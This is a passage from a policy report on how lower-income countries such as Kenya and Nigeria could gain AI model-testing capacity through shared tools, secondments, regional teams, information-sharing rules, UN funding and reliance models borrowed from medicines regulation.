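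Scientists from non-member governments attended the Network's San Francisco meeting, and the Network planned a meeting at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, although India isn't a member. Nigerian or South African officials could probably sit in on technical sessions without joining if they asked, which would be an inexpensive first step.

### Dropping the word "safety"

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* highlights the removal of "safety" from the network's name. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word from their own institutes' names earlier in 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the new name as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous, comparable ways of evaluating AI.

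The United States gives blunter reasons for staying in the network. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for American interests there. Measurement was probably work that all ten governments could still agree on.

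This may be only a small loss for a health ministry, because measurement is the skill it lacks. The members still test how models respond to harmful requests, and they agreed in February 2026 that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures. But the new name doesn't commit anyone to a view about which results are unacceptable, so a ministry that learns from the Network how to measure unsafe replies in Kiswahili will have to decide for itself how many are acceptable.

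### Tools, joint work and people

Free software is the easiest thing to share. Anyone in Abuja has been able to install Inspect and Moonshot since May 2024, and an office that uses them keeps records in the same format as the institutes. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the two institutes share such software by default, because it reveals no company secrets and helps other governments contribute. AISI added an Engineering Playbook in July 2026.

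Software also has the longest record of being shared, but a country can download all of it and still have nobody who uses it. The software also doesn't come with the private test questions or the experience needed to notice that a score looks wrong.

Institutes share prompts, marking guides and practical experience through joint tests. Kenya now has people who have graded Kiswahili replies and written fraud scenarios for AI agents. They have less experience of running models, because Singapore ran them in the ten-language exercise.

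Changing that would cost little. Each member could run the tests in its own language and compare its scores with the lead institute's. If the Nairobi team scored 71% and the Singapore team 80% on the same Kiswahili prompts, they would have to find out why. Perhaps one had left out an instruction or used a compressed copy of the model. The Network's first exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method can affect results. Members would learn to track down such differences, which is a large part of a tester's job and can't be learned from marking replies.

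Training passes on skills that are hard to write down. An engineer from Nigeria's NCAIR who spent six months at AISI would see which test runs the team discards and how it argues with a developer about a bad result. Back in Abuja, the engineer could set up a test alone and train two colleagues. No institute has publicly announced a secondment scheme for officials from any of the four countries.

Seconding ten engineers a year to AISI would cost $550,000, or $55,000 each for salary, flights and six months' London rent. That is less than 1% of AISI's annual funding. Vetting is a bigger obstacle than money. An institute that handles company secrets would keep visiting officials away from the most instructive work for at least the first few months. Some visitors would also never go home, because AISI or a developer would offer them several times their government salary. Sending two people from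 the same office, on contracts that require them to return for two years, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### One machine and one team for several countries

At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly fund the pools, which are so far only a proposal.

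Testing would need very little of such a pool. Suppose four governments each tested one open-weight model a month, and each test used eight GPUs for a week. One eight-GPU machine could serve all four, since the tests would take 48 weeks a year. At the subsidised price of India's AI mission, a year of this testing would cost about $82,000. Most governments would presumably want a pool for building and retraining models, which takes far more computing. The testers would need a guaranteed slot, or they would wait behind the model builders.

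A shared team would be more valuable than a shared machine. Africa has no regional safety institute yet. If South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya split the $1.5 million annual cost of a team of fifteen, each would pay $500,000 a year, slightly more than the estimate for a national office of four people who commission and read tests. Each government would still need somebody at home to act on the results.

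Languages cross borders, which is a good reason to form a regional team. A Kiswahili test would serve Tanzania and Uganda as well as Kenya, and a Hausa test would serve Niger as well as Nigeria. Developers would also need to negotiate with only one office.

An AI institute set up by treaty could be slow to start. The African Union adopted the treaty for an African Medicines Agency in February 2019, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025. Nigeria and South Africa, which have two of the continent's strongest medicines regulators, stayed outside it for years. Governments would argue over which capital should host an AI institute too. An existing university group could start the work on a grant, and a treaty could follow once there was an institute worth joining.

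### Results and access at second hand

An institute can also share its test results. The receiving state can't check them, but it can use them to warn its banks or choose a different model. Anyone can use the public reports from London and Washington in this way. How much the members tell each other in private isn't known.

In 2025, Thurnherr proposed a way for Britain and the United States to sort their information before sharing it with the Network. The table lists the main items.

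| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep back for now |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Unfinished research | Test results from before a model's release |
| Standards for tests and for judging risk | Detailed test methods | Early access to models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Forecasts of what models will be able to do | Weights and other company secrets |
| Lessons on how to build an institute | Test results, once a model is out | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

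The items in the left-hand column would help Kenya or Nigeria with tests they could almost run already. Most of what they can't get anywhere else is in the right-hand column. Thurnherr's reasons for restricting that material are sensible, since a leak could help criminals or rival states. She allows that some of it could still go to trusted allies one at a time, but none of the four countries is an obvious candidate.

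Sharing access to a model goes a step further. Britain and the United States jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released in late 2024, so close allies can share access if the companies agree. Canada instead signed an agreement with its own developer, Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. A country without a frontier developer can't do that, except India, which has influence over the companies that build its national models.

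Another version needs much less trust. Kenya could send AISI 500 Kiswahili questions about pregnancy. AISI would put them to an unreleased model and send back the replies for Kenyan midwives to mark. Kenya would have no access to the model or its weights. The developer would have to agree, but it would reveal little beyond some text about antenatal care, and it would get free marking in a language it probably tests badly. Kenya could later compare this score with the one from its own test of the released model. There is no public record of anyone doing this with an unreleased model.

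That arrangement would still depend on AISI having access to the model. The White House's short-lived request to keep new models from British testers would have stopped Kenya's questions too.

### Hiring someone independent

A government can also pay an outside evaluator to run a test. It gets a report and learns how to specify one, but it doesn't learn how to run the test itself unless the contract requires the evaluator to hand over the scripts and data, which a careful buyer would insist on.

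Independent evaluators may soon see more of what happens inside AI companies than most governments do. In September 2026 several leading AI companies called for outside organisations to work inside them as "embedded" evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make this credible. An AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and the evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Brookings also published a commentary on the companies' promise, titled *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

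The letter's conditions would also suit a ministry's contract. IDinsight's warning about evaluators who repeat the seller's claims matters most when the seller pays for the evaluation. If embedded evaluators start work, governments outside the United States could ask them to add a module in Hausa or isiZulu, and could pay for the translators. That would be far cheaper than negotiating their own access, although the companies would still decide who gets access.

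### What to disclose, and to whom

Whoever runs the test has to decide how much to reveal. The fullest advice is in the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share*, published in July 2026 as part of the Network's work. It recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they should report the test's purpose and method, the model version and settings, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

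The institute would hold back questions about weapons or cyberattacks, which could teach readers something dangerous, and detailed jailbreak results, which would amount to instructions for misuse. It should also keep a large share of the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. An evaluator can still describe how the team wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps publish a few invented examples.

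How much to withhold depends on the reader. Suppose a Canadian team finds a way to make a model write convincing fake loan messages in Hausa. The developer should get the full method to fix the fault, and the public should get a general description. The institute also describes an intermediate group of "trusted actors", such as governments and designated networks of evaluators, who may get sensitive details under suitable controls. It lists members of the Network among its example recipients for jailbreak results.

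That puts Kenya on the list, while Nigeria, where most of the victims would be, has to argue for inclusion. The institute doesn't exclude non-members, but it doesn't explain how a government earns trust. Computer emergency teams have long handled a similar problem with the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels each warning with a colour that tells the recipient how widely to share it. All four countries have such a team, so findings about hacking or fraud could go through these teams without a new body.

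Private test questions also give the poorer countries something to trade. A set in Yoruba or isiZulu, kept by a government office and refreshed every year, would be valuable to AISI or a developer because neither could easily write one. Nigeria could offer to run a Yoruba set in exchange for results it can't produce itself.

### Contracts, secrets and national interest

The institutes that know most about frontier models learned much of it under agreements with the companies. Thurnherr warns that if the British or American institute shares too much, the companies may stop giving it information, since neither institute has relied on a law that forces disclosure. So an official at AISI may know that a model has a weakness but be unable to tell a colleague in Nairobi.

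Some of that depends on how the agreement is drafted. An institute could ask for a clause letting it share results with other governments once the model is released, at least results about safeguards in particular languages. A developer would probably let it share findings about bad medical advice in Kiswahili, but not a method of breaking into banks.

The most dangerous findings may not reach other countries' institutes. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government, the only government the statement mentions, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods.

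Secrecy is easy to defend here, because anyone who learned the method could use it on systems that haven't been repaired. Other countries did get what they most need, the advice to move to newer "post-quantum" standards that don't share the weakness. Nigeria's central bank can follow that advice without knowing the mathematics, but it can't judge which of its systems to replace first or how long it has. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and few African banks will move as fast. A Nigerian official with a trusted contact in London or Washington might at least learn how urgent the move is for Nigeria.

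Governments also deliberately keep things from each other. On the day it announced the Network, the United States set up a separate task force, with the National Security Agency among its members, to test models for nuclear, biological and cyber risks, and it kept that work to itself. The Network doesn't include China, whose companies make many of the open-weight models that a poor ministry could afford to host. Members can test those models after release, as the American institute has done, but they can't use the Network to ask the Chinese government what it knows about them.

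Institutes can also share too much. Thurnherr points out that if they all use the same methods, they will all make the same mistakes. That is a reason for Kenya or India to repeat a few foreign tests with their own methods, even where the first result is probably right.

### Money from the UN and the African Union

The United Nations has been trying to include the countries left out of the Network. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

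Kenya's mission in Geneva and the office of its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, helped convene the roundtable on evaluation that IDinsight ran alongside the dialogue, together with the Gambian mission, the UN Foundation and the campaign group Lawyers Hub Kenya. Delegates received a policy brief on a free playbook for evaluating generative AI, which IDinsight had written with the Agency Fund and the Center for Global Development. It recommends that ministries track figures they can already collect, such as how long consultations take and how often staff override the tool, and keep tracking them after launch. IDinsight hopes that governments will define good performance for their own services and stop merely certifying that a tool meets criteria written elsewhere. Governments can do all of this without a frontier lab's permission, but it won't show them what the underlying model can do.

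On 23 November 2026, at the end of the Barbados summit, Guterres called on governments to start talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, basic transparency requirements and support so that every country can take part. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described it beforehand as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure, rather than a treaty or regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

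Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to push for his deadline. The American government, which said in New Delhi that it opposed global governance of AI, sent a senior diplomat to Barbados. It may tolerate a voluntary framework, though perhaps not one that includes independent oversight of American companies.

Gill also cited World Bank figures to show how unequal the starting points are. High-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams, and low-income countries have six. None of the four countries in this report is low-income, and each has at least one team, so they are better placed than the comparison suggests.

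One possible source of money is the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that Guterres has proposed. At the New Delhi summit in February, he had set a $3 billion target for such a fund. A quarter of that would pay for the fifteen-person testing team in fifty countries for ten years. But the fund would also cover skills, data and computing, which have more supporters than testing, and the $3 billion is a target rather than pledged money. The Barbados summit ended with a "call to action" that urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more, but it doesn't specify an amount for any of them.

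The African Union's position is similar. Its Continental AI Strategy, from July 2024, encourages members to write national strategies and build skills. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to draw on public, private and charitable money. Neither the strategy nor the fund has a published budget for testing models. The African Union relies on outside partners for much of its programme budget, so an institute it hosted would probably depend on foreign donors, as Kenya's strategy did.

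So far, most of the money has moved between rich members. In July 2025, for instance, Canada's institute signed a $1 million partnership with Britain's to research how to make AI systems do what people intend.

### Translators for richer countries?

Kenya's part in the Network's tests may have helped the richer members more than it helped Kenya. Singapore designed the exercises and owned the software, Britain led the work on hacking, and Kenya translated and marked. The tests gave the richer members data on how models behave in Kiswahili, which is useful to them and to the companies. If the Network closed, Singapore would still have a testing system, while Kenya would have four people with some experience, who might have no employer.

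A related worry is that the lead institute chooses what counts as harm. Countries that join late and bring no money will tend to mark answers to test questions that others wrote.

Part of this criticism is unfair to the translators, who caught mistakes in Kiswahili that no engineer in London would have noticed. The midwives' test also begins with marking, so a Kenyan ministry can reuse that part of the work soonest. Without other institutes, a ministry would know only what the developer publishes and would depend on the developer, which has more to gain from a flattering report than Singapore does.

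The complaint about who runs the models is mostly right about the early exercises, but the members could divide the work differently. Kenya could lead the next exercise on fraud by phone message, since it has more experience with this than any other member. Every participant could receive the full records, the scripts and the right to rerun the test. The lead institute could pay the markers at the same rate wherever they live. The published report lists who did what, so any of these changes would be easy to check.

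Whether membership in the Network makes a lasting difference depends as much on Kenya's government as on Singapore, because the ministries will learn to test AI only if the government employs people who can do it. Membership could even make things worse if the government cites it, instead of doing more, whenever somebody asks about AI safety. Countries outside the Network can't cite membership, but they also don't get the practice in testing.

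### How medicines regulators rely on each other

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes Guterres telling the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. Of the three, medicine is the closest comparison for a state that can't do its own tests. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that only about three in ten national drug regulators work well, but the rest still have to decide which drugs to allow.

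Many medicines regulators use what the WHO calls reliance. A regulator gives significant weight to a review that a trusted regulator has already done, but still makes the final decision itself and is responsible for it. In October 2025 South Africa's regulator approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, with the help of the European review and about three months after a favourable European opinion. A full review from scratch would have taken much longer and would probably have reached the same answer.

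The WHO also runs a procedure for medicines it has checked itself. The manufacturer agrees to let the WHO share its confidential reports with a national regulator, which promises to protect them and aims to decide on the medicine within 90 days. Neighbours can also share the work. In ZaZiBoNa, a scheme that Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started in 2013, one country's reviewers assess a drug, another's check the assessment, and the group sends the company a single list of questions. Each government then decides for itself whether to approve the drug. The smaller regulators learn by reviewing, as Kenya would by running its share of a joint test. Switzerland's regulator also invites African colleagues to take part in some of its own reviews.

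Most of this would transfer to AI fairly well. Regulators have an answer to the language problem too. When they doubt that a foreign trial holds for their own population, they can ask for a "bridging study", a small local trial that checks only what might differ. The midwives' test of the chatbot in Hausa is much like a bridging study. The ministry would accept Britain's findings on hacking and pay only to answer the questions that Britain couldn't.

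The comparison is weaker on three points.

| | Medicines | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same product? | A tablet approved in Europe has the same contents in Durban, and the maker must report changes | The developer may update the model at any time, and each local firm adds its own instructions |
| Is there a foreign decision to rely on? | Yes, a formal approval with a published standard behind it | Usually only a report, with no pass mark |
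| Why would the maker agree to share its file? | It can't legally sell the drug without a licence | In most countries it needs no licence |

On the first problem, *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, warns that yearly certificates go out of date when models change every week. It describes plans for a common protocol that would give a test in Nairobi the same weight as one in New York. The protocol would also help with the second problem, but it would take years. For now, a ministry can get round both by testing the exact version it buys and testing again when the firm changes it.

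The third point matters most. The WHO can share a company's file with Zambia's regulator because the company wants to sell there and asks it to. An AI developer whose chat app is already widely used in Zambia has no similar reason to agree to sharing. The closest thing to a licence is a public contract. A health ministry could refuse to pay for a chatbot until the developer of the underlying model let a foreign institute or an independent evaluator share its report on the model with the ministry.

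Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants to go further. In November she was asked whether her government should be able to cut off its access to a frontier model in an emergency. She said yes, and that "It has to be a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer could lose its business without noticing. Losing India's business would be much harder, and so would losing that of a dozen African health ministries that bought together.
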